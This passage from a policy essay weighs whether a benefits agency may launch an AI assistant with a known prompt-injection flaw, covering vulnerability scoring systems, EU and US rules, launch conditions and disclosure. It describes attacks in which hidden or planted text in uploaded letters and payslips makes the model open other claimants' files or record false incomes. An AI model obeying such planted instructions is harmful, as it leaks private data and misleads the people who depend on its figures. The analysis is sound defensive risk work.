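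Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, propose using simulation to show such losses. They drew on more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents to sort failures into 29 groups, and they score each by likelihood and impact, adjusting for context and remaining risk. Their impact calculation gives extra weight to severe outcomes. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly picks random values for the uncertain inputs to show the range of possible results, including rare disasters that don't show up in a single score.

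The benefits agency could do this in a spreadsheet by simulating 10,000 years of operation and looking at the worst 100. The result would still depend on how likely the agency assumed a huge leak to be, and it has little data on that for a new system. It should therefore also set a limit on the worst case, and reject any version in which one letter can make the system open every file, even if the average result is good. A favourable result would still not settle the moral question of whether the agency may expose some claimants to harm so that others are paid sooner.

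### Scores that security teams already use

Agencies already have several tools for deciding which software flaws to deal with first. Each may help with part of the estimate, but none calculates whether a launch is worthwhile.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. Analysts use fixed criteria to rate how an attacker reaches the flaw, how complicated the attack is, what access it requires and whether it depends on another person's actions. They also rate the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The version 3 formula combines the three kinds of damage as 1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*), so a flaw that both leaks and alters files scores higher than an otherwise identical one that only leaks them. Version 4.0, the latest, rates damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to connected systems.

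NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS does not measure risk. CVSS roughly indicates how easy an attack is and how much harm it could do. Its base score does not estimate how many people will try the attack, and CVSS ignores the benefit of running the system. Analysts also apply it inconsistently. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 196 CVSS users in which people disagreed with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier ratings, about the same flaw.

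The questions used to set CVSS scores fit AI flaws poorly. *SkillVetBench* (2026) examined add-on skills for AI agents and found that prompt injection flaws had an average CVSS score of 3.57, which counts as low severity. Flaws that exposed data averaged 1.84, although the language model used as a judge in the study rated them suspicious. The model could be wrong, so the disagreement does not prove that the CVSS scores are wrong. But an agency that handled flaws strictly in order of CVSS score could leave a flaw that exposes case files near the bottom of its list.

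*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) tested whether existing tools can tell attacks on language models apart. The researchers had three language models rate 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, using CVSS and three other scoring systems, then averaged and reviewed the ratings. The scores hardly varied, so they would be of little use for deciding which attack to deal with first. Averaging may have removed some real differences, but the researchers also identified a more basic problem. These tools were designed to rate data breaches and outages, and a jailbreak can defeat a model's safeguards without causing either.

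The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) comes closer to estimating how likely an attack is. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, describes an EPSS score as the probability that attackers will exploit a published flaw within 30 days. A machine-learning model calculates the scores every day from about 1,400 signals, including public attack code and reports of attacks.

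According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, version 5 of EPSS, due for release in June 2026, covers more than 318,000 flaws. The company, which builds the model, measures how well it ranks flaws that attackers exploit above those they do not. Version 5 scored 0.633, up from 0.514 for version 4. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1.0.

Earlier versions of EPSS missed many attacks. Hellsten and colleagues cite a study of 600 flaws from 2024, in which only 19.9% of those that attackers later exploited ever had an EPSS score above 0.5. More than 22% had no score before the attacks began. Another study they cite found that scores were more than three times as likely to rise as to fall over 360 days. This gives the agency another reason to keep revising its estimate of *r*.

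Hellsten and colleagues convert a 30-day score into an annual one with the same formula they use for repeated attempts. A 5% chance per month becomes about 46% per year. The formula assumes that the monthly chance stays constant, which they call naive.

EPSS scores only published flaws that have a CVE identifier, and the flaw in the benefits assistant probably doesn't have one. Even for a flaw that EPSS covers, the score estimates the chance that attackers will exploit it anywhere, which may be much higher than the chance that they will exploit it at one particular agency. The agency can still use EPSS for the ordinary software that the assistant runs on.

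Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* explains that Carnegie Mellon University created the method with CISA in 2019, and that CISA then made its own version for government and critical infrastructure. It has five questions, which the benefits agency could answer without a CVE identifier:

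1. Are attackers exploiting the flaw? Not yet, but the testers have demonstrated an attack.
2. How much control would an attacker gain? The letter can make the assistant read files, and perhaps change them.
3. Can an attacker automate the attack? Probably, since a program could generate and upload letters.
4. How much do essential services depend on the system? Very little before launch, but more with every caseworker the agency moves to other duties.
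5. Could the attack harm the public? A leaked address could put someone in danger.

The answers lead to one of four decisions: Track, Track*, Attend or Act. Track requires no immediate action, and Track* calls for closer monitoring. Attend involves supervisors, and Act also involves the organisation's leaders. The questions are useful for an AI system because they cover the people affected as well as the technology. But the decisions differ mainly in how quickly CISA recommends remediating the flaw, from the normal update schedule to as soon as possible. If nobody can remediate the flaw, the tree can show how senior the people in charge should be, but not whether to launch.

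CVSS, EPSS and SSVC often give different results, as expected, because they assess different things. In the study of 600 flaws, only five ranked in the top 100 on all three of these systems and a fourth made by Microsoft. An agency could therefore make a flaw look urgent or unimportant through its choice of tool, so it should choose its tools before it sees the results.

### Scores made for AI

OWASP's draft, version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), is an attempt to correct CVSS for AI agents. OWASP argues that an agent can turn a minor flaw into a serious one, because it can take a hostile instruction and carry it out with its own tools. The calculation has three steps:

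1. Start with the flaw's CVSS 4.0 score.
2. Rate ten features of the agent, including its autonomy, tools and memory, at 0, 0.5 or 1 each. Divide the total by 10, and multiply the result by the gap between the CVSS score and 10. Multiply again by 0.50, 0.97 or 1.00, depending on whether a working attack exists, and add the result to the CVSS score.
3. Multiply the total by 1.00 for weak protections, 0.83 for partial ones or 0.67 for strong ones.

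One of OWASP's examples is a prompt injection that gradually changes an online assistant's goal until the assistant gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1. The agent's features add up to 6.5, and a demonstration of the attack exists, so the second step adds 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0. The final score is 7.1, which counts as high. Strong protections would lower it to 4.7.

OWASP concludes that when most of the score comes from the agent's features, the organisation should restrict the agent instead of concentrating on the underlying flaw. For the benefits assistant, this would mean limiting its tools and access to files, as the dollar calculation also suggests.

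The agency can't put the scores themselves into that calculation, for example by using 7.1 as *L* and subtracting it from a benefit of $400,000 a month. OWASP warns that the scores show only an order, so the difference between 5 and 6 does not represent the same amount of harm as the difference between 9 and 10. It tells users not to average scores, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equally urgent.

AIVSS scores may also do little to distinguish more serious flaws from less serious ones. The CVSS scores of OWASP's ten worked examples range from 2.1 to 9.4, but their final AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven of the ten count as critical. The examples illustrate serious risks and assume weak protections, so high scores are not surprising. Still, an official who received ten such results would have little basis for treating some flaws as more urgent than others.

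The third step can lower a score by at most a third, because OWASP judges that no protection can remove all the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. OWASP calls this limit provisional. Restricting the assistant's access to files could reduce the agency's expected loss by far more than a third, although a careful analyst would also account for the restriction by lowering the CVSS score and the rating for the agent's tools. OWASP is also drafting a version of SSVC for AI agents, which may be more useful for a launch decision because its result would be an action instead of a number.

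### Fix, mitigate, accept or defer

ENISA's *Secure by Design and Default Playbook* (2026), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, offers a simpler way to turn these estimates into a decision. It tells manufacturers to rate each flaw as critical, high, medium or low, and to note whether it is exposed to the internet and whether attackers already exploit it. They should then quickly choose one of four responses: fix the flaw now, mitigate it, accept it for a limited time, or defer it and give the reasons. ENISA wrote the playbook for small companies that make digital products, but the benefits agency could apply the same choices:

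- Fix now if programmers can remove the flaw in time, or if the expected loss before the fix arrives would exceed the benefit of launching early. In the second case, the agency delays the launch.
- Mitigate if a protection would reduce the expected loss by more than it takes away from the benefit.
- Accept for a limited time if the benefit still exceeds the expected loss with the protections in place, and the worst case is tolerable.
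- Defer if the flaw can do no harm yet, for example because it affects only a feature that the agency has not switched on.

The time limit on acceptance suits prompt injection because *p* can change with the next model and *r* with the next published attack. ENISA wants each accepted risk to have an owner, an expiry or review date and a record of any compensating controls. An agency that accepted the risk for six months would have to repeat its tests and calculation before continuing.

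ENISA's four responses do not include abandoning the product, but its conditions for release can still block a launch. If a part of the product is exposed to the internet, any critical or high-severity flaw in it must have a patch or a mitigation before release. Under this rule, the agency could not launch the original assistant with the leak that its testers demonstrated if it rated the leak as critical or high. With a CVSS score like the average of 3.57 in *SkillVetBench*, the leak would count as low severity and the rule would not apply. The agency should therefore base its rating on the effect of the testers' letter, which caused one claimant's file to be sent to another.

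## When is going ahead justified, and when is it not?

The benefits agency now has a rough idea of what each version of its assistant would gain and lose. It still has to decide whether it may expose some claimants to harm so that others get their money sooner. There are four main answers. The European Union's answer is never to release a product with a known flaw that attackers can use. American federal rules let an official knowingly accept a limited risk. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre suggests that some jobs are unsuitable for a language model. The Pentagon argues that delay is the greater danger.

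### Never releasing a known exploitable flaw

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Annex I requires these products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" (European Parliament and Council, *Annexes to the Regulation*).

The case for a flat rule against launching with known vulnerabilities is that a manufacturer close to launch is a poor judge of its own product. It has already spent money on the launch, and the people who would suffer from an attack have no say. Buyers can't inspect the software, so they depend on the company that knows about the flaw. A rule that binds every manufacturer also keeps careful ones from losing customers to careless ones when they stop to fix something.

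The rule applies only "where applicable", on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment. Under the Act, a vulnerability is also exploitable only if an attacker could effectively use it under practical operating conditions. For example, if a thief could skip a phone's password check only by opening the phone and firing a laser at the chip, the manufacturer could reasonably conclude that the flaw is not exploitable.

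Whether a flaw is exploitable also depends on the protections already around it. The flaw shown by the testers' white-text letter was clearly exploitable, because an attacker only had to upload such a letter. Once the database restriction was in place, a manufacturer in the agency's position could argue that the leak was no longer exploitable, even though the model would still follow the hidden instruction.

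On July 27, 2026, the European Commission published guidance on the Act as document C(2026) 5252. *Product Risks Today* (2026), by the international law firm Freshfields, describes how the guidance treats an exploitable flaw found shortly before release. The manufacturer may weigh a short delay against releasing on schedule, provided that it bases the decision on risk. It has to consider how severe the flaw is, how easily attackers could exploit it and what harm they could do. It can weigh these against a genuine reason for fixing the flaw slightly later, for example that a later update might fix other vulnerabilities too, or that an immediate fix might needlessly take a critical system offline.

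In both examples, a fix is expected, so they don't support releasing a product with an exploitable flaw that the manufacturer can neither remove nor contain.

Freshfields also reports that cost, commercial strategy and appetite for risk are not, on their own, grounds for leaving a known vulnerability unaddressed. Two other accounts of the guidance support this. The security firm SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) says that none of the three is enough by itself to show that a manufacturer has dealt with a risk adequately. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), by Orrick, another law firm, says that manufacturers must meet a regulatory standard of security, not one based on their own tolerance for risk. The words "on their own" leave room for cost as one reason among several.

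Orrick notes that if the available measures can't reduce the risk enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. Warning customers is not enough. In SCHUTZWERK's example, telling customers to use a product only on trusted networks does not make up for a control interface that fails to check who is using it.

The release rule will not apply until December 11, 2027, when most of the Act takes effect, although reporting duties began in September 2026. Products already on the market by then will have to meet it only if someone substantially modifies them. The Act mainly binds manufacturers, but Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* notes that importers and distributors have duties too.

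The guidance is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (cyberresilienceact.eu, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026). Its status is also slightly unclear. Orrick says the Commission adopted it on July 27, but Freshfields wrote on September 1 that the Commission had not yet formally adopted it because not all the language versions were ready.

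The Act would probably not cover the benefits agency even if the agency were in Europe. According to Orrick, the Act covers software that a manufacturer supplies for users to run themselves, such as a downloaded program, but usually not software they can only use remotely, and claimants use the assistant through the agency's website. The Act would cover a document reader that a company sold to a European agency to install on its own computers.

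The main objection to a flat rule is that a flawed product may still be better than what people rely on in the meantime. If claims take months to process by hand, holding back a slightly unsafe assistant could do more harm than releasing it. That harm ends once the flaw is fixed, but prompt injection has no known fix, so the harm would continue indefinitely. A rule about *known* flaws can also reward manufacturers for not looking for them, although the Act limits this by requiring regular, effective tests for as long as they support the product.

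### Accepting a limited risk knowingly

The argument for letting an official accept the risk is that every system carries some risk, and someone has to weigh it against the system's benefits. That person should know the facts and be accountable for the result. Comparing benefits with expected losses supports this view, since a system with an unfixed flaw can still do more good than harm.

The official also needs to know how bad the outcome could be and what prevents a worse one. The risk that claimants may be able to tamper with their own files is fairly specific, but "the risk of prompt injection" could mean anything from a badly worded reply to the loss of every case file in the country.

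SCHUTZWERK suggests that manufacturers keep a register with an entry for each risk. At the benefits agency, the entry for the leak might read as follows:

- Threat: text in an upload tells the assistant to open a stranger's file.
- Function affected: access to case files.
- Assumption: claimants upload documents only after logging in to their own accounts.
- Protection: the database opens only the logged-in claimant's file.
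- Evidence: the results of the testers' attempts to get around that restriction.
- Decision: who accepted the remaining risk, and what they told claimants about it.

In practice, the official may not know enough to make an informed decision. In *Outpaced*, Carroll (2026) studied how the American military authorizes software, using government documents and the experiences of officials, programme managers and contractors. Some authorizing officials are responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. They often lack technical knowledge of a system, so they judge its security partly by whether the paperwork looks complete. Assessors routinely ask for irrelevant documents about physical hardware when a system runs in the cloud. Carroll expects AI to widen this gap in expertise.

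Carroll also describes "authorizing official shopping", in which a project looks for any official willing to take it on. This gives projects a reason to seek out officials who seem to ask for less. An acceptance obtained that way is weak evidence that the risk is acceptable. Carroll's evidence is qualitative and mostly military, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

The benefits agency's testers could show the official the problem in a few minutes by uploading the letter while the official watches a stranger's address appear in the reply. The official would not need to understand how language models work.

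### Keeping language models out of some jobs

David C's advice can be turned into a test that begins with the job:

1. Assume that someone will eventually get the model to follow hostile instructions.
2. Work out the worst that person could do with the model's tools.
3. Restrict those tools with ordinary software, and work out the worst case again.
4. If the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, do the job without a language model.

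This has a practical advantage over relying on a measured success rate, which keeps changing. Suppose a charity gave an assistant that answers messages from the public access to the addresses of people hiding from violent partners. If even one leak is intolerable, the charity should not use the assistant, whether attacks succeed 8% of the time or 0.1%. An assistant that only summarises public leaflets could be acceptable at either rate.

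David C warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He also fears a repeat of SQL injection's history. Programmers first described that attack in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had dealt with the flaw. Practices improved only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. Organisations are now adding language models to most kinds of software, and they could be in a worse position than those website owners, who could at least have used parameterised queries.

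"Tolerate" has no fixed meaning in this test, so two careful officials could agree on the worst case and still disagree about whether to launch. The test also leaves out how the alternative performs. Caseworkers can be fooled too, for example by a caller who pretends to be a claimant's husband, so an agency that could not tolerate any leak would also have to stop them from answering the phone.

A fairer test would compare the assistant with the caseworkers, including on how far one successful trick could spread. A caller who fools one caseworker has to start again with the next, but a letter that fools the assistant may work in every office that uses the assistant, and a program can upload that letter a thousand times overnight.

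### Treating delay as the greater danger

On January 9, 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. It says the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what its developers or operators intend. An assistant that obeys instructions in a stranger's letter is imperfectly aligned in that sense.

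The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats barriers in authorization and testing as "operational risks". Many detailed security requirements come from the department's own policies rather than from acts of Congress, so the board could waive them if they slow delivery.

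This view is persuasive because officials' reviews of systems are biased toward delay. The harm from holding back a useful system is harder to see than a breach, and Carroll found that authorizing officials answer for breaches but can't be held accountable for the harm a delay causes. Asking for another document is therefore the safe choice for the official.

Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who "firmly believed" that software was the reason a group of civilians had died. Fixes for known problems had been waiting for authorization. An Amazon Web Services employee told Carroll that slow authorization can make it harder for the company to offer more secure designs in its government cloud services.

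Congress has responded by making it harder for officials to delay. Section 1521 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires deadlines and written reasons for delays, and lets projects appeal. The department must also report to Congress on its authorization decisions.

There is still little evidence of harm. The officer's account is one person's belief, and Carroll gives no details that would show whether the fixes could have saved anyone. Carroll also searched public and internal government sources for baseline figures on how long authorizations take, and found none. The best numbers come from a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, in which authorization took up to 36 months. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for logins or access to official websites.

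The officer's example also gives little support for launching new systems with known flaws. The delayed software was meant to fix problems that were already causing risk. Approving fixes faster makes existing systems safer, whereas launching the original benefits assistant would create a risk that claimants do not currently face.

Dropping security tests also wouldn't remove much of the delay that Carroll describes. For new suppliers, a disproportionate share of it comes early, when they have to find an official with the right authority and enough time, and then learn what that official wants. Carroll recommends publishing the requirements and using AI to attack systems continuously throughout their lives. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the department, had proposed skipping compliance work before authorization. Carroll rejects this because a financial penalty can't repair the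 damage if an unassessed system exposes sensitive data.

*Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), a law article from George Washington University, criticises the strategy for presenting oversight and speed as a zero-sum choice. It argues that the board lets officials negotiate away governance that had been a baseline. It also objects to the requirement that contracts permit "any lawful use", because this shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government. The department would then have more need of its own checks, which the board would have the power to waive.

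War also makes a known flaw more dangerous, because a capable enemy is looking for it. Speed may matter more on a battlefield than in a benefits office, but the chance that someone will exploit a flaw the department left unfixed also matters more there.

### What the disagreement depends on

Much of the disagreement is about the harm the existing process already does. The EU's flat rule mostly leaves this out, and the Pentagon assumes the harm is large. The benefits agency can measure the harm. It knows how long claimants wait, and it could find out how many fall behind on rent and how often caseworkers send a letter to the wrong person. It also has to check that the assistant would shorten the wait. If medical assessments hold up most claims, reading payslips faster will not help. Even if the assistant would help, hiring temporary staff might do as much without adding a vulnerability.

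People also disagree about whether gains to some can justify losses to others. Thousands of claimants might each get their money three days sooner, while one woman's address reaches a violent former partner. She also gets her money sooner, but that doesn't make up for the danger she is in. Adding up the benefits and losses hides that nearly all of the harm falls on her.

Asking for consent would help if claimants had a real choice. If the paper form takes six weeks longer, a claimant who is behind on rent can't realistically refuse the assistant. Claimants also can't consent for other people named in their files. A bank statement may name a brother or an employee who never applied for anything, and a leaked case file exposes them too. The agency therefore has to limit the possible harm even if every claimant consents.

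If planted text lowers someone's payment, the agency can correct the file and pay the difference, provided that somebody notices, but it cannot undo a leak. The risk of permanent harm usually favours waiting, because an agency that waits can still launch later. But waiting can also do permanent harm. If a family loses its home in March, an assistant that launches in June will be of little help to them. In such cases, both launching and waiting risk permanent harm, so the agency has to compare the two rather than wait by default.

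Finally, a temporary exception may become permanent. There seem to be no good figures on how long accepted weaknesses stay open in government systems, but Carroll provides indirect evidence. Continuous monitoring became a formal requirement in 2014, yet programmes rarely achieve it. Authorizing officials instead approve systems for one to three years and review them when the approval expires. A weakness accepted at the start could go unreviewed for most of that time.

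Even regular reviews may not end an exception. Suppose the agency accepts a risk for six months at a time, and each review has an 80% chance of renewal. On average, the exception will last 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 months. Using the invented figures from the earlier calculation, the version that stops attackers after 10 attempts has about a 25% chance of at least one successful attack in six months, but about 76% in 30 months. An official who would accept only the lower figure should decide, before signing, what would prevent a renewal.

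Officials can delay approval because they fear that exceptions will become permanent. In Carroll's hypothetical case of software for a drone swarm, the official demands every security measure at once because the project team might add nothing more after approval. If officials could trust that an approval would expire, they might approve a limited version sooner.

### Conditions for going ahead

No law sets out a complete test for these decisions. The arguments above support launching with a known, unfixed vulnerability only if the agency meets all of these conditions:

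1. The system helps people more than the existing process and any safer alternative would. A promised launch date and money already spent are not benefits.
2. No fix is close. If a fix will arrive next week, the agency gives up only a week's benefit by waiting, which rarely justifies exposing people who did not agree to the risk.
3. Ordinary software limits what one successful attack can do, and persistent testers have failed to get past that limit. Filters and better-trained models do not meet this condition.
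4. The expected benefit is greater than the expected loss, including losses to people outside the agency.
5. Staff can notice the remaining kinds of harm and correct them. Any harm they can't correct must be minor or very unlikely.
6. People can decline to use the system without waiting much longer or losing money.
7. An official who has seen the attack, and is free to refuse, accepts the risk for a fixed period. The system stops at the end of that period unless the official signs again.

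The condition that people be able to opt out needs exceptions. An agency can't offer that choice for a fraud detection system, for example, because fraudsters would use it to avoid detection. In that case, the agency would need a stricter limit on the harm the system can do to innocent people.

### Cases that rule it out

Some facts should normally prevent a launch even if the expected benefit is large:

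- One attack could do grave, permanent harm, and the only protection is the model's own behaviour or a filter.
- The agency could remove the flaw after a short delay, and its only reasons for not waiting are cost, its schedule or its own tolerance for risk.
- Nobody would be able to tell that an attack had succeeded.
- The agency could not switch the system off, because nobody would be left to do the work.
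- The official would have to sign without seeing the test results, or has no real power to refuse.

In an emergency, if people will die without a system, exposing their records may be the lesser harm. The agency should still ask which parts of the system the emergency requires. After a hurricane, it might need software that reads thousands of damage reports quickly, but the software would not need access to every case file in the country. Removing access is often quicker than building a new protection.

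### The decision on the benefits assistant

The agency should not launch the original assistant. A single letter can expose any claimant's file, only the model's behaviour prevents this, and the agency can't undo a leak. The case for launching the protected version, in which the model reads documents without access to any tools, is much stronger.

| Condition | Original assistant | Protected version |
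|---|---|---|
| Helps more than the alternatives | Probably faster than caseworkers alone | Uncertain, because caseworkers still approve each change |
| No fix is close | True of prompt injection, but not of hidden text | True of prompt injection |
| Limit on one attack | None | The model cannot open files or write replies |
| Benefit exceeds expected loss | No, on the invented figures | Likely, if it still saves enough staff time |
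| Staff can notice and correct harm | Not a leaked address | A false income, if they compare it with other records |
| People can decline | Only if the agency keeps a paper route | Yes, if paper claims take about as long |
| Acceptance for a fixed period | Would not make the leak tolerable | Six months, in one office |

The protected version would probably miss the January launch date, because programmers have to build it and testers then have to attack the database restriction and the other protections. The agency also has no good reason to launch before programmers fix the assistant's failure to log claimants out.

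The main remaining risk is a false income in a claimant's file, especially one caused by text that someone else planted. A hostile former employer could hide a line in a payslip that makes the model record too high an income, and the claimant would lose money through no fault of their own. The agency should therefore show claimants the recorded figure and let them correct it before it affects a payment.

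Before launching in one office, the agency should also test how many planted false figures its caseworkers catch. If they miss many, the protected version does not meet the condition about noticing harm, and the agency needs a better check. The agency should then compare the assistant with an online form where claimants type their own figures. If the form saves caseworkers about as much time, the agency should launch it instead.

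## What must the agency explain, and have agencies done so?

If the benefits agency launches the protected version of its assistant in one office, it still has to explain why it is running software that it knows an attacker can fool. Several groups will rely on that explanation, each to make a different decision.

### Who needs to know what

| Reader | What they have to decide | What they need |
|---|---|---|
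| The director of claims, who accepts the AI risk | Whether to sign | A demonstration of the attack, the test results, the independent reviewer's comments, and the options if the answer is no |
| Oversight bodies, such as OMB, auditors and congressional committees | Whether the decision was sound | The full record as it stood on the day of signing, including the restricted parts |
| Caseworkers | Whether to trust a figure on the screen | What a tampered payslip can look like, which fields the model gets wrong, and whom to call |
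| Claimants | Whether to upload a document or send paper, and whether to challenge a figure | What the software does, what can go wrong, and how to check and correct the result |
| Other agencies running the same model | Whether their own system has the flaw | The text of the attack, the version of the model, and the protections that failed |

OMB requires caseworkers' training to be specific to the AI system and how the agency uses it. A caseworker would not learn from a general AI course that a payslip can contain text that people can't see.

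Claimants have weaker guarantees. Langevin (2026) notes in *Who Governs Government AI?* that the Biden administration's OMB memorandum required a plain-language public notice for AI systems that affected rights or safety, and that the current memorandum replaces this duty with looser language about seeking public feedback. Outside a pilot, the current memorandum therefore may not require the benefits agency to warn claimants about the flaw, even though it could harm them.

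Other agencies need to know the limits of the tests as well as the results. OMB tells agencies to share AI models and code, and to reuse one another's assessments of how well AI performs. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in an interview for *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) that staff will pick up a model reviewed for one mission and use it for another, where the privacy analysis could be entirely different. A tax office might give the benefits agency's model the power to send email, then rely on test results from a version that could not send anything. The benefits agency should therefore list the tools and connections that its testers tried.

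### The parts of an adequate explanation

OMB's AI impact assessment already covers much of what an explanation needs, but it does not have to explain why a known flaw remains unfixed. An adequate explanation would have nine parts:

1. The flaw and the evidence for it. The agency should record who ran the tests, how many attacks they tried and how many worked.
2. Why nobody can fix it in time. "No known fix", "the vendor declined" and "we need three more weeks" are different reasons.
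3. The alternatives, including waiting and doing the job without AI, with the reason for rejecting each.
4. The benefits compared with the existing process, using measurements where the agency has them.
5. The protections, and what testers did to get past them.
6. The residual risk, described as harm to people. "A claimant could be underpaid for a month" is more useful than "medium".
7. Who accepted the risk, by name and position.
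8. The date on which the acceptance expires.
9. The stop conditions. These are events or measurements, fixed before launch, that require the agency to restrict the system or switch it off.

An agency can fill in all nine parts with vague statements and explain nothing. For example, it can claim "robust safeguards" for any system. If it instead reports that testers tried 600 times to open another claimant's file and failed every time, others can repeat the test to check the claim.

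### A public statement and the record behind it

Here is what the benefits agency might post on its website and in the waiting room. The names, dates and figures are invented.

> **How we read payslips at the Eastfield office**
>
> From March 1 to August 31, 2027, the Eastfield office will use AI software to read the payslips you upload. We expect this to cut the usual wait for a decision from 19 days to 16. The software can make mistakes. Someone can also cause a mistake on purpose by adding misleading text to a document, and nobody has found a way to prevent this completely. The most likely result is a wrong income figure. The software's AI model cannot open claimants' files or send messages. A caseworker will check the software's figure against your payslip before it goes on your file. We will then show you the figure, and you can correct it before it affects your payment. You can send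 paper payslips instead, and we aim to decide those claims just as quickly. We will switch the software off if it causes anyone's information to reach the wrong person, or if it leads to more wrong payments than typing in the figures by hand does. R. Alvarez, director of claims, approved this trial, which ends on August 31 unless the director approves it again.

The internal record covers the same decision for the official, the reviewer and any later auditor:

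| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Flaw and evidence | The model can follow text in a payslip and return a false income. Testers planted visible text in 400 payslips, and the model returned the planted figure for 22. Annex A has the wording. |
| Why there is no fix | Prompt injection has no known fix. On January 12 the vendor declined to give a date for an improvement. |
| Alternatives | Online form: in a two-week trial, 31% of claimants typed their gross income instead of their net income. Temporary staff: twice the cost per claim. Next model: no release date. |
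| Benefit | Decisions three days sooner, estimated from 1,200 old claims. |
| Protections | The model has no tools. Caseworkers caught 19 of the 22 false figures. Testers made 600 attempts to reach another claimant's file, and all failed. |
| Residual risk | Three of the 400 tampered payslips got past both the model and the caseworker. A claimant who does not check the figure could be underpaid for a month or more. |
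| Reviewer's objection | Caseworkers knew about the test and may catch fewer false figures on an ordinary Friday. The director ordered an unannounced test by April 30. |
| Accepted by | R. Alvarez, February 17, 2027, after watching the attack. Expires August 31. |
| Stop conditions | Any disclosure of one claimant's data to another; more than 2 wrong payments per 1,000 payslips, the rate for manual typing; one working day with nobody reading alerts. Annex B has the alert settings. |

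The public statement leaves out most of the numbers, which claimants don't need in order to choose between uploading and paper. If the internal record leaked, it would not contradict the statement, as it would if the agency had told claimants that the software was secure.

The reviewer's objection belongs in the record even though the director went ahead. From it, an auditor can see that the director knew about the weakness in the test, and the agency has something specific to check in April.

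### Openness and the risk of helping attackers

The case for secrecy is that publishing a flaw makes it easier to exploit. In the earlier dollar calculation, publishing a letter that worked made the limit of 10 attempts useless. Even a general warning might give a fraudster the idea.

But prompt injection is widely known, so anyone who learns that a language model reads the uploads can guess that planted text might work and try it. Hiding the flaw's existence therefore does little to slow a competent attacker, and it keeps claimants from watching for wrong figures. The agency has much more reason to hide the exact words that worked, because attackers would then have to find them on their own.

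| Usually safe to publish | Better kept in a restricted annex |
|---|---|
| A language model reads uploads, and text in them can mislead it | The wording and position of text that worked |
| What a successful attacker could and could not reach | Account permissions, and any route that testers found and nobody has closed |
| The kinds of protection in use | Filter rules and limits on attempts |
| Overall test results with the protections in place | Results for particular phrases, employers or page layouts |
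| The events that would make the agency stop | Alert settings, which an attacker could stay just below |
| Who accepted the risk, and until when | The names of other agencies that still have the flaw |

Overall test results are the hardest to decide whether to publish. An attack success rate of 3 in 400 probably won't attract many attackers, but a rate of 1 in 3 might. If an agency considers its rate too dangerous to publish, it should ask whether the system is safe enough to launch.

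When a flaw can be fixed, the agency should publish the details only after the vendor has had a chance to fix it. For example, the agency should first report the document reader's handling of white text to the vendor and to other agencies that use the reader. It can't apply the same rule to prompt injection, because it would be waiting indefinitely for a fix.

The GAO's public summary of its covert tests of four AI platforms is an example of partial disclosure because it does not identify which product produced which attack plan. A member of Congress can still act on the finding that all four helped plan attacks, and an attacker learns little from it. An agency choosing among the four products would need the fuller version of the results.

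OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets a useful rule for withholding information from the public lists that agencies must keep of their uses of AI. An agency may leave out only the details it cannot release and must publish the rest. It may not withhold details to avoid embarrassment or to hide inefficiency, a mistake or a violation of the law. The benefits agency could apply the same rule to its annex and have somebody outside the project team decide what goes in it, because a team that has just put its launch at risk might honestly mistake an embarrassing fact for a dangerous one.

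### What agencies have to publish

OMB's memorandum on AI, M-25-21, lets agencies waive minimum practices, such as testing or independent review, for high-impact AI. Each agency must publish a summary of every "determination and waiver", with the justification, as far as law and policy allow. An agency that has none must say so.

OMB's reporting instructions gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to post the waiver summaries on their websites. If an agency leaves AI uses off its public list, it must still publish how many of those uses have a waiver and how many requirements it has waived for each. The Defense Department does not have to publish a list of its AI uses, but it must publish its waivers. Intelligence agencies are exempt from both duties.

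It is less clear what agencies must publish about determinations. In the memorandum, "determinations" seems to include an official's finding that a use of AI is not high-impact, even though OMB presumes it is. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), issued under the Biden administration, asked agencies for information about determinations, extensions and waivers. The section on summaries in the newer instructions covers only waivers.

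Some agencies may read the duty narrowly. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, a small agency that hears workplace safety disputes, describes the duty as covering "waiver determinations". It complies in one sentence on its AI web page, *Super Intelligence*, stating that it has no active written determinations or waivers. On that reading, an agency would not have to publish its reasons for deciding that a risky system is not high-impact.

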